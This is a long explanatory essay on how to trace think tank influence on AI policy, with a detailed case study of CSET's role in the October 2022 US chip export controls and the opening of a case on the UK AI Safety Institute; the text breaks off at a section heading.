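# Think tank influence on AI policy: eleven case studies

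## How a think tank's influence on a policy can be traced

A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces policy research and tries to get it used. Many now work on artificial intelligence, and some have claimed credit or been blamed for US and UK decisions about which chips American firms may sell to China, how governments test new AI models, and what safety duties California places on the companies that build them. These claims are hard to test because each concerns the cause of a single event, which nobody can rerun. Political scientists still have methods that can rule out some claims and strongly support others.

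### Think tanks, lobby groups and advisory committees

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of "think tank". Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, defines it narrowly as an independent nonprofit that represents no particular interest and relies mainly on expertise and ideas to influence policy. This definition excludes university centres and yields a count of 306 think tanks in the United States in 1996. James McGann, in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016), includes bodies attached to a university, a party or a government, provided they are permanent. McGann's definition fits AI policy better, because university centres, and sometimes advocacy groups, do much the same work in that field as traditional think tanks.

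A lobby group represents members or clients. Rich points out that when AARP, the American association for older people, publishes research, legislators also have its millions of members in mind. A think tank represents no such group and depends on people believing its work.

American tax law instead draws the line at attempts to influence legislation. According to On Think Tanks' *Think Tanks and Tax Status*, most US think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits their political activity, and some have moved part of their operations out of that status to lobby. But Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* explains that charities need not count nonpartisan research as lobbying, and Political Law Briefing (2026) lists another exemption for certain technical advice that a government body requests in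 writing, unprompted. A think tank may therefore help write a bill without that work counting as lobbying for tax purposes.

Official advisory bodies work under tighter rules than think tanks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a committee that advises the US executive branch must file a charter, balance the points of view among its members and comply with open-meeting requirements. A think tank chooses its own staff and subjects and can meet officials in private.

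### Routes into a decision

A published proposal is the easiest route to trace, since it is dated and anyone can compare its wording with the eventual rule. Formal consultations, in which a government invites written comments, are nearly as easy to trace. Submissions from many organisations are often public, so a researcher can check who else asked for the same thing.

Private drafting help leaves much less evidence. A legislator's aide or an official asks an outside expert for suggested text, the expert sends it, and the exchange may become public years later or never.

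People also carry ideas into government themselves. McGann's Brookings chapter lists providing a place for public figures who are out of office, or expect to enter it, as one of a think tank's functions. The Brookings Institution, for example, helped design the Congressional Budget Office in the early 1970s, and Rich recounts that the Brookings economist Alice Rivlin then became the office's first director. Staff moves also matter in the history of the October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China. Experts can also bring ideas into government on secondment, a temporary post during which they often stay on their home institution's payroll.

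The arrangement is more open in California, where an outside organisation can act as a bill's sponsor. The sponsor proposes or backs the bill and works for its passage, while the legislator who carries it is its author. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had such sponsors.

### Why credit is hard to establish

Knowing the route an idea took does little to show that the think tank influenced the policy. A post on the website On Think Tanks explains how a claim of influence can be wrong. The policymaker may have already decided and cited the study afterwards to justify the choice. Other organisations may have been saying the same thing, so the idea would have arrived anyway. Or the change may already have been coming, and the think tank at most sped it up.

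Officials also choose their advisers. The party that controls Congress decides who is invited to testify at its hearings, so a witness whose advice becomes law may have been invited because the committee already agreed with it.

Few of the people involved have a reason to play down a think tank's influence. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Donald Abelson describes think tank directors who give scholars and possible funders different answers about their impact. One admitted to scholars that measuring it was "virtually impossible", but directors tell possible funders that they have "enormous influence" and point to media citations, downloads and appearances before committees. These measures count what the organisation did and are little help in explaining what the government decided. Critics can exaggerate a think tank's influence too, because a rule looks more suspect if a small circle of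 experts wrote it than if officials already wanted it.

John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, once compared competing claims of credit for a policy to a celebrity paternity dispute in which several men came forward as the father. He observed that policy has no equivalent of a DNA test to establish who was responsible.

### Policy windows

The best-known account of how ideas become policy is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". *Multiple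 Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as individuals who invest time, energy and resources in pursuing change.

In AI, the obvious candidate for a policy window is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit ChatGPT and similar systems with making the public and policymakers aware of AI's risks, after which demand surged for the few experts available at the time. No think tank opened that window, but those with a proposal ready could use it. This is a form of influence, but it affects the content of a policy more than whether a government acts.

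A proposal that reaches the agenda can still fail. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) reviews later work that separates an agenda window, from which a proposal emerges, from a decision window, in which vetoes, party numbers and bargaining determine whether it passes. Kingdon thought researchers were peripheral to the decision stage. Rich disagrees, having found that many think-tank experts had become aggressive advocates and even brokers of compromise. If Rich is right, tracing a think tank's influence requires looking beyond its reports to what its experts did while the decision was being made.

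An explanation based on policy windows can fit almost any policy once it has passed. DeLeo and colleagues repeat an earlier review's complaint that users of the framework share its terms without agreeing on what they mean. Of 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, they counted only 334 that applied the framework. Showing that one organisation influenced one decision requires a stricter method.

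### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about an event by checking whether the steps it requires took place. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains the method's tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes investigates what killed a racehorse trainer.

One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible weapon. The case against him would have been much weaker if he had been unarmed, but plenty of innocent people carry heavy sticks. This is a hoop test. A claim must pass it to survive, but passing proves little. The opium hidden in the stable boy's curried mutton is a smoking gun. Only a member of the trainer's household could have chosen curry for dinner, so the clue nearly proves that the plot began in the household, though Holmes could still have been right without it.

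The difference is one of degree, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose we start out 50% confident in a claim that a think tank shaped a rule. For each piece of evidence, we multiply the odds that the claim is true by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Confidence if we find it | Confidence if it is absent |
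|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the proposal came before the decision | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun: an official's email pastes the group's text into the draft | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

A missing email barely dents the claim because most such emails never become public. A proposal that came too late all but kills it.

Most evidence is weaker than either of these. Collier calls it a straw in the wind because it shifts the odds only slightly, though several straws can add up. The evaluation guide BetterEvaluation warns that evidence that confirms one explanation and also rules out the rest is rare. A clue's strength also depends on background knowledge. The surgical knife in the trainer's possession is a smoking gun only if such knives are very unusual. Similarly, a number that appears in both a think tank's report and a law is a smoking gun only if that number is very unusual.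 Rival explanations can also both be true. For example, officials may have wanted a rule for their own reasons and taken its wording from outside.

### Four questions for a claimed win

To have influenced a decision, a proposal must have come before it. This is the simplest hoop test, and some organisations fail it. Rich's chapter *Policy Influence* (2009) describes a Senate aide who received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute in 1971, days after the Senate had voted on the programme. The relevant date is when officials made up their minds, which can be months before the announcement. A proposal published after that date may still have influenced the decision if drafts had circulated privately beforehand.

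A think tank's influence is easier to trace when the decision matches its proposal in details that others had not proposed. A law "requiring safety testing" could have many sources. An odd threshold, an unusual definition or a copied sentence has far fewer possible sources, and can even be conclusive evidence of influence. Researchers still need to check whether both texts borrowed from an older one, and whether an official had told the think tank what was coming.

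Emails, acknowledgements, consultation responses, employment records and participants' accounts can document the route by which a think tank influenced a policy. A meeting is evidence of access but not of influence, and participants' accounts may be biased by concern for their reputations. A lack of records is weak evidence against a claim that a think tank privately helped with drafting, but much stronger evidence against a claim that its public campaign influenced a legislature.

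The hard question is what would have happened without the think tank. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of work, the grant's impact may be far less than the full value of Alice's results, because another team might have found them anyway. For a policy, the counterfactual has to include the other think tanks, the companies, the officials' own plans and whatever crisis was in the news. Nobody can observe it, but one can look at what officials were drafting before the think tank arrived, what similar governments did without it, and whether opponents had the votes.

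### Three groups, one policy

Suppose a government has a 60% chance of adopting a rule if three think tanks stay silent, an 88% chance if any two of them push for it, and a 90% chance if all three do. All three push for the rule, the government adopts it, and each think tank claims credit.

Together, the three groups raised the chance by 30 percentage points, but removing any one group lowers it by only 2. If each group reports the full 30 points to its donors, the claims total 90, which overstates the joint effect. Adding up what each group contributed given the other two yields 6, which understates it. The efforts overlap, so individual contributions need not sum to the joint one. Giving each group 10 points may be a fair way to divide the credit, but it does not show what would have happened without a particular group.

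Assuming the campaigns never backfired, the rule would have passed anyway in two thirds of the cases in which it passed (60 out of 90).

All these percentages concern whether the rule passes. A group can also influence when it passes or what it contains, and may be decisive for one of the three and irrelevant to another. A government that is certain to regulate large AI models still has to choose a size threshold, which may come from a single memo. Another group might change nothing in the text but bring the rule forward by a year. Saying that a group "shaped" a policy doesn't distinguish between these effects, usually to the advantage of whoever makes the claim.

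### Open Philanthropy and shared funding

Open Philanthropy, a funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, comes up repeatedly in disputes about AI policy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports having helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and dates its work on AI safety to 2015. It also credits its grantees with leading "major wins" in housing law, so funders claim credit for policy changes as well. Campos and Schiff report that by 2023 the funder had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI, which made it the main grantmaker in that field.

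Agreement among a funder's grantees does not by itself show that the funder is directing them, though critics tend to infer this when several grantees push the same proposal. The critics have some grounds for suspicion. Campos and Schiff write that the money let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences through many channels, and McGann's Brookings chapter classes a think tank as only "quasi-independent" when one donor supplies most of its money and also has significant influence over its operations. But a donor's share of the budget does not establish that influence. Funders look for people who already agree with them, so grantees would tend to agree with one another even without instructions. Grantees also sometimes disagree. Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants a pause in advanced AI development.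 Evidence of direction would be something like a condition in a grant, an instruction about a particular bill, or a position that changed once the money arrived.

Three grantees of the same donor who recommend the same rule are weaker evidence of broad expert support than three organisations with nothing in common. If one donor keeps all three groups in the example going, the rule loses 30 points when that donor is removed, unless other donors step in, compared with 2 when any one group is removed. People in the field have argued about replacement funding in the case of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped the company speed up AI development, and defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere.

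## The October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the US government stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Several of the officials who designed the policy had come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had been publishing papers on chip controls since 2019. Those papers advised against part of the policy, so the case for think-tank influence is less simple than the officials' backgrounds suggest.

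### What the rule restricted

An export control requires a government licence to send specified goods or technology abroad. Before October 2022, most Chinese companies could buy the best American AI chips without one. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) showed that the general controls on China did not cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Tighter rules applied to the Chinese military and to organisations on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist.

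Under the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, required a licence to export certain chips to anywhere in China. The requirement applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. This puts different chips on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. The bureau would review most applications with a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement a ban in practice.

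Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the 16 bits gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit, and the chip's links to other chips run at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The limits match the A100 so closely that officials probably chose them to cover it.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explained the link-speed condition in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published that month. Large AI models are trained on many chips wired together, so the condition covered data-centre chips but not those in games consoles. It also let Nvidia avoid the controls with the A800, a chip it designed for Chinese customers. The A800 had the same computing speed as the A100, and therefore the same score of 4,992, but its links ran at only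 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one. Nvidia adapted its newer H100 in the same way and called it the H800.

The bureau later concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025). In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition and added a test of performance density, or computing performance relative to chip size. This change ended sales of the A800 and H800. Ben Buchanan, one of the White House officials behind the policy, said in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that the rule should have included the density measure from the start.

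The rule also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. According to Allen's CSIS analysis, the restrictions covered equipment for making processors at roughly 16 nanometres and below, short-term memory at 18 nanometres and below, and storage chips with 128 layers or more. Chinese factories already working at those levels also lost access to some older tools. Americans needed a licence to help these factories, even with servicing, which mattered because the machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers.

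Most advanced chips are products of factories in Taiwan and South Korea and never pass through the United States. To reach them, the bureau used the foreign direct product rule, under which American export law can cover goods made abroad with American technology. For an AI chip, the rule works in three steps:

1. Did the maker use specified American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from it? For an advanced chip the answer is practically always yes.
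2. Does the chip meet the performance test?
3. Does the seller know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is?

If all three answers are yes, a Taiwanese factory needs an American licence to ship to a Chinese customer. The October rule created two such provisions, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and extended an older one to cover 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

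The bureau published the controls without asking for comments first, citing urgency and a legal exemption for military and foreign affairs. It accepted comments afterwards, until 12 December. There are therefore no public submissions from before the decision to show who asked for what. The evidence on influence consists of published papers, job histories and what officials have said since.

### What CSET and the AI commission proposed

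CSET opened in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy and with Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, as its director. That December, CSET researcher Saif Khan published the center's first paper on the subject, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019). Khan concluded that the foreign suppliers China would find hardest to replace were those of photolithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sold the advanced types, and ASML alone sold the most advanced, at more than $100 million each. Without these tools, and American and Japanese machines for other steps, China's factories would eventually fall back to 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 or less.

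Khan wanted China to keep buying chips. If Chinese factories could not make advanced chips, China would depend on imports from the United States and its allies, who could then refuse to sell to particular buyers or for particular uses.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), his colleague Carrick Flynn called chipmaking equipment a high priority for controls and AI chips "not yet a promising target". He argued that the order mattered because China would build its own chip industry if Washington blocked the chips while China could still buy the machines. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When export controls kept Intel's Xeon processors out of it, Chinese engineers used a local design, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

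The fullest version came in January 2021, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). It listed eight options and recommended denying China chipmaking tools, then refusing chips to its military, its supercomputing centres and human-rights violators. Khan insisted that exports to other Chinese buyers remain "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies for the domestic industry. He warned that losing the revenue from Chinese customers could irreparably harm American chip firms.

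The same paper described the foreign direct product rule, which officials later used to do what Khan advised against. The government had applied the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020, and the paper presented applying it to chips as an option. In a short passage on AI governance, Khan called this option the "simplest and most powerful" way to monitor AI chips and, if necessary, keep them from particular users, but he wanted it used narrowly.

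Buchanan, also at CSET, wrote about why computing power mattered. His "AI triad", as CSET summarized it, held that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that Washington worried too much about data and too little about computing power. That helps explain why chips appealed to officials, since a government can stop a chip at a border far more easily than an algorithm. Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a February 2020 CSET paper on working with allies to shape the course of AI.

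The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, reached similar conclusions. In a passage quoted by the law firm MassPoint, it advised controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". In its 2021 final report, it set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny was a member of the commission, so its advice was not entirely independent.

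Other people had the same idea. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) discussed such controls months before CSET's first chip paper, and Flynn thanked Leung for help with his. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, which quotes Mark Esper as defence secretary and so dates from 2019 or 2020, also identifies chipmaking equipment as perhaps the best target. By the time Joe Biden took office, controlling equipment was close to conventional wisdom among the few people who thought about the question, so a rule that did so is not by itself evidence of CSET's influence.

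### From Georgetown to the White House

The Wire China, whose reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the best account of what happened next. By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had joined the administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the AI commission. They and other CSET alumni worked at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and the White House science office. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate.

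According to The Wire China, the team had instructions to work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan to limit China's access to the tools. They then extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from filling the gap. The plan therefore started from roughly the point CSET's papers had reached and went further.

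At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on the Ukrainian border, Sullivan asked why the government wouldn't also use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. The government did so in February 2022, immediately after the invasion. Officials had therefore chosen the rule for China by the end of 2021, and Biden had approved the chip controls by early 2022.

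Buchanan gave ChinaTalk a similar account. He said that a small group arrived in 2021 with convictions about computing power that they could not yet prove, and that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while the rest of the government worried about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He said the theory had been worked out in 2019 and 2020, and getting the agencies to act on it was the slow part. In one meeting, a colleague congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on his theory and reminded him that they were there to deal with practice.

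### The ban that the papers advised against

The October rule was stricter on chips than on equipment, whereas a reader of CSET's papers would have expected the opposite. The chip controls applied to every advanced factory in the world and every buyer in China, including companies with no known military ties. The equipment controls mostly restricted American tools and left the US government to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs. Both agreed in January 2023, but their rules stayed looser than Washington wanted. Buchanan acknowledged to ChinaTalk that the team could have used the foreign direct product rule to ban equipment sales outright, as it did for chips. His interviewer pointed out that sales of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began.

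People from CSET helped write a rule so unlike CSET's advice partly because they had stopped believing that anyone could separate civilian buyers from military ones. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China tries to make commercial technology available to its armed forces, and the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this made it harder to tell which goods would end up in forbidden uses. Allen, writing for CSIS, drew the same lesson from the restrictions on Intel's Xeon chips. Flynn had used those restrictions to warn against chip controls, because he saw China replacing the missing chips with its own. Allen focused instead on a military university that went on building supercomputers with banned Xeons, bought through shell companies, which is an argument for banning the chips for all buyers.

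Their view of AI had also changed, or at least Buchanan's had. He told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as research showed that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared to confirm this. If any large cluster of chips might produce a strategically important model, "peaceful, commercial use" is no longer a safe category. Chhabra said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that language models had been a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses to explain to others. Still, GPT-3 came out eight months before Khan's January 2021 paper, so new evidence can't be the whole explanation. Khan was that paper's only named author, and Buchanan has described his own view as "always maximalist", so CSET's published advice may never have reflected the views of all its staff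 who later became officials.

Lobbying may explain why the equipment controls were weaker. A person familiar with the discussions told The Wire China that the three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, cooperated enough to convince many officials that narrow, targeted rules would work. A former Commerce official said that Nvidia, by contrast, "wanted no line to be drawn", and thought the company might have had more say over where the line went if it had accepted one.

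The gap between paper and policy is smaller on the timing of the controls. Flynn opposed imposing chip controls before equipment controls, and the October rule imposed both together. Allen defended the rule on those grounds. In August the government had sent letters restricting Nvidia's and AMD's best chips, and when this became public in September, critics said the policy would hand the Chinese market to Chinese designers. Allen agreed with their reasoning, but the October rule also denied those designers the factories they would need.

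A Commerce official also defended the controls with an argument that had appeared in the papers. Khan had written in 2021 that by controlling its own tools the United States would put more "skin in the game" and so invite Dutch and Japanese cooperation. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, defended acting before the allies had agreed as a way to "show that we had skin in the game". The phrase is too common to be strong evidence that he drew on Khan's work.

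CSET's papers gave officials a description of the supply chain and a list of legal tools, but did not settle how far the controls should go. Khan and his former colleagues made that choice in government, under Sullivan and Biden, and it differed from what a reader of the January 2021 paper would have expected. The papers may have helped their authors get hired, which would be a form of influence, but none of the officials' accounts provides a test of that.

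### Would it have happened anyway?

Some of the controls would probably have happened anyway. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the results were disappointing because companies could still supply it from factories outside the United States. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's most advanced machines. McGuire told The Wire China that these moves showed the government already had the tools to cut China off. The instruction to work on equipment controls came during the transition, before the new team had much chance to persuade anyone from inside. It's hard to imagine any administration after 2020 leaving equipment exports unrestricted.

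Reports about weapons gave officials another reason to act. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted seven Chinese organisations, among them the chip designer Phytium, for supporting China's military modernisation. The bureau referred to these listings in the October 2022 rule, saying that computing facilities at such organisations helped to design hypersonic missiles, stealth technology and nuclear weapons. Officials did not need a theory about AI to find that alarming. But the weapons evidence alone does not explain why the government moved from blacklisting particular organisations to restricting chip exports to China as a whole.

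The Taiwan crisis came too late to have caused the decision. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island on 2 August 2022, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters and sent almost two hundred aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone. A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" and made work already under way more urgent. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which was about to enter full production. These pressures may have moved the date by weeks or months, but Biden had approved the controls half a year earlier.

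The chip ban is the part of the controls that seems to have depended on particular people. In 2023 the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. In December 2024 Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". She favoured other parts of the 2023 revision, and a dispute that year is only indirect evidence about 2022. Still, it suggests that the limits on chips would have been looser without a determined group in the White House. Two US allies, the Netherlands and Japan, had the same information about China and acted only under American pressure, though they also had more to lose from a quarrel with Beijing.

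Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow and to "use a scalpel", but on technological competition with China in general he told them to "go for the jugular". These mixed instructions left a good deal of discretion to the people who wrote the details.

Most of those people are describing their own achievement, so their accounts warrant some caution. But Buchanan gave Sullivan much of the credit and claimed none for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. A former official from the Commerce Department, which wanted milder rules, told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing" from the first day and that the team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

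Allen judged CSET and the AI commission to be the "two most influential" bodies outside government in thinking through possible policies and their consequences. He works for a competing think tank, so he has little reason to flatter them. But his claim is about who did the thinking, and it would be true even if officials had ignored half the conclusions.

On this evidence, tighter equipment controls were likely regardless of who staffed the White House. A ban on AI chip exports to all of China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, was much less likely without Chhabra's group. CSET's share of the credit is less clear. Matheny had run a government research agency before he ran CSET, and could have reached the White House without working at a think tank. CSET's strongest claim to credit is that it brought these people together and gave them two years to learn about chips before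 they had power over chip policy.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) gave a more critical account of these events. The newspaper obtained papers on Buchanan's appointment through a freedom-of-information request. They show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

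The charge is based on CSET's funding, nearly all of which came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz had already complained to federal agencies that AI fellows hired under this law might be serving their organisations' funders. He claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside".

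Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's views.

CSET published its main papers on chips between December 2019 and January 2021, and Buchanan's *Foreign Affairs* article appeared in the summer of 2020. Moskovitz acquired his stake in Anthropic after most or all of this work was published, so a wish to protect the investment can't have produced the ideas. The reimbursement means the government, not CSET's donor, ended up paying for Buchanan's work. The Washington Examiner did not report that any funder gave instructions or that any position changed when money arrived.

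That does not fully answer the complaint. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can rarely prove why an official acted, and one donor provided most of the funding for the institution this team came from. The links have also grown since then, as Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which gives the company an advocate who knows the controls well. His later job is weak evidence of his motives in 2021, when Anthropic was a new company with no products on sale.

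The article's statement that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" is wrong, or at least imprecise, because a reader would take it to mean the controls that Buchanan helped to create. The government never rescinded the October 2022 rule. The statement almost certainly refers to the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, a separate measure that Biden's officials finished, as TIME reported, with a week left in office. That rule would have limited sales of AI chips to countries worldwide, with a particular focus, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024), on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

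### Tighter rules, then new sales

Biden's officials kept adding to the controls until they left office. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to take both steps earlier.

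The second Trump administration at first went further on chips. Nvidia had answered the 2023 revision with the H20, which reversed the A800's compromise by combining fast links with only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export it anyway. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, objected that a ban on a chip designed to meet American rules went too far. Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction, and ITIF argued that the controls were speeding up China's efforts to supply itself, much as Flynn had predicted for chip controls without equipment controls.

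By August Trump had changed his mind, and the government let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell the MI308 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had gone directly to the president. Officials told The Wire China that hardly anyone was left to argue against the sales, because the administration had gutted the National Security Council. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". A Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China policy (2026) likewise found that the greatest difficulty lay in designing institutions that could sustain a strategy across administrations, more than in tools or resources.

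The administration tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. On 29 August 2025 it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to ship tools to their own factories in China. So after Chhabra's group left, the government loosened the chip ban, which CSET's papers had advised against, and tightened the equipment controls they had recommended, at least in this respect. The president had changed along with the staff, so this is weak evidence of the staff's influence. But it fits the view that equipment controls had broad support in Washington, while the chip ban needed officials inside the administration to defend it.

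In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is far stronger than the H20 and scores about 15,800 on the 2022 test, more than three times the limit that kept the A100 out of China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review. The October 2022 licence requirement and the equipment controls remain in force, but the government no longer refuses licences for these chips almost automatically.

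## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

In November 2023 the British government opened the AI Safety Institute, the first state body dedicated to testing advanced AI models for danger. It began as a taskforce that ministers had announced that March with a broader purpose. Former think-tank staff shaped much of the American chip policy from inside government, but those with a plausible share of the credit for the British institute include an official advisory council, two former party leaders, the heads of three AI companies, an entrepreneur and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Some of the proposed explanations don't fit the dates.

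| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The AI Council sends ministers a memo on large language models |
| February 2023 | Tony Blair and William Hague publish their first report on science and technology |
| March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| April 2023 | The government commits £100 million to the taskforce |
| May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
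| 12 June 2023 | Sunak announces that the three companies will give Britain early access to their models |
| 13 June 2023 | Blair and Hague propose a safety laboratory called Sentinel |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| September 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 2 November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

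Later accounts often leave out the March announcement. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), published only weeks afterwards, mentioned it and cited that month's government review of defence and foreign policy. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) dated the taskforce to April, when ministers committed the money. Both dates are before the Downing Street meeting in May.

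### The AI Council's seven functions

The AI Council was a group of outside experts who advised the government. In its December 2022 memo, written within weeks of ChatGPT's release, it urged ministers to build national capability in large language models and to start by asking universities and companies what kind of intervention would help.

A subgroup led by Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, set out the details in April 2023, listing seven functions for Britain to develop in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The first was a "proving ground" for testing what the models could do and where they failed, including before release. The others, which included a good deal of industrial policy, were responsible research practices, private sector growth, adoption in areas of social need, shared infrastructure for open research, international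 collaboration, and access to the systems that national security required.

Of all the outside proposals, the council's memo had the best timing. It came three months before the taskforce and was addressed to the ministers who set it up. But the taskforce only loosely matches the proposal, which recommended fast action and consultation without specifying what form they should take. With ChatGPT in the news, ministers were probably hearing the same advice from many people. The memo may well have hastened the taskforce, but little in the taskforce's design can be traced to it.

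### Blair, Hague and Sentinel

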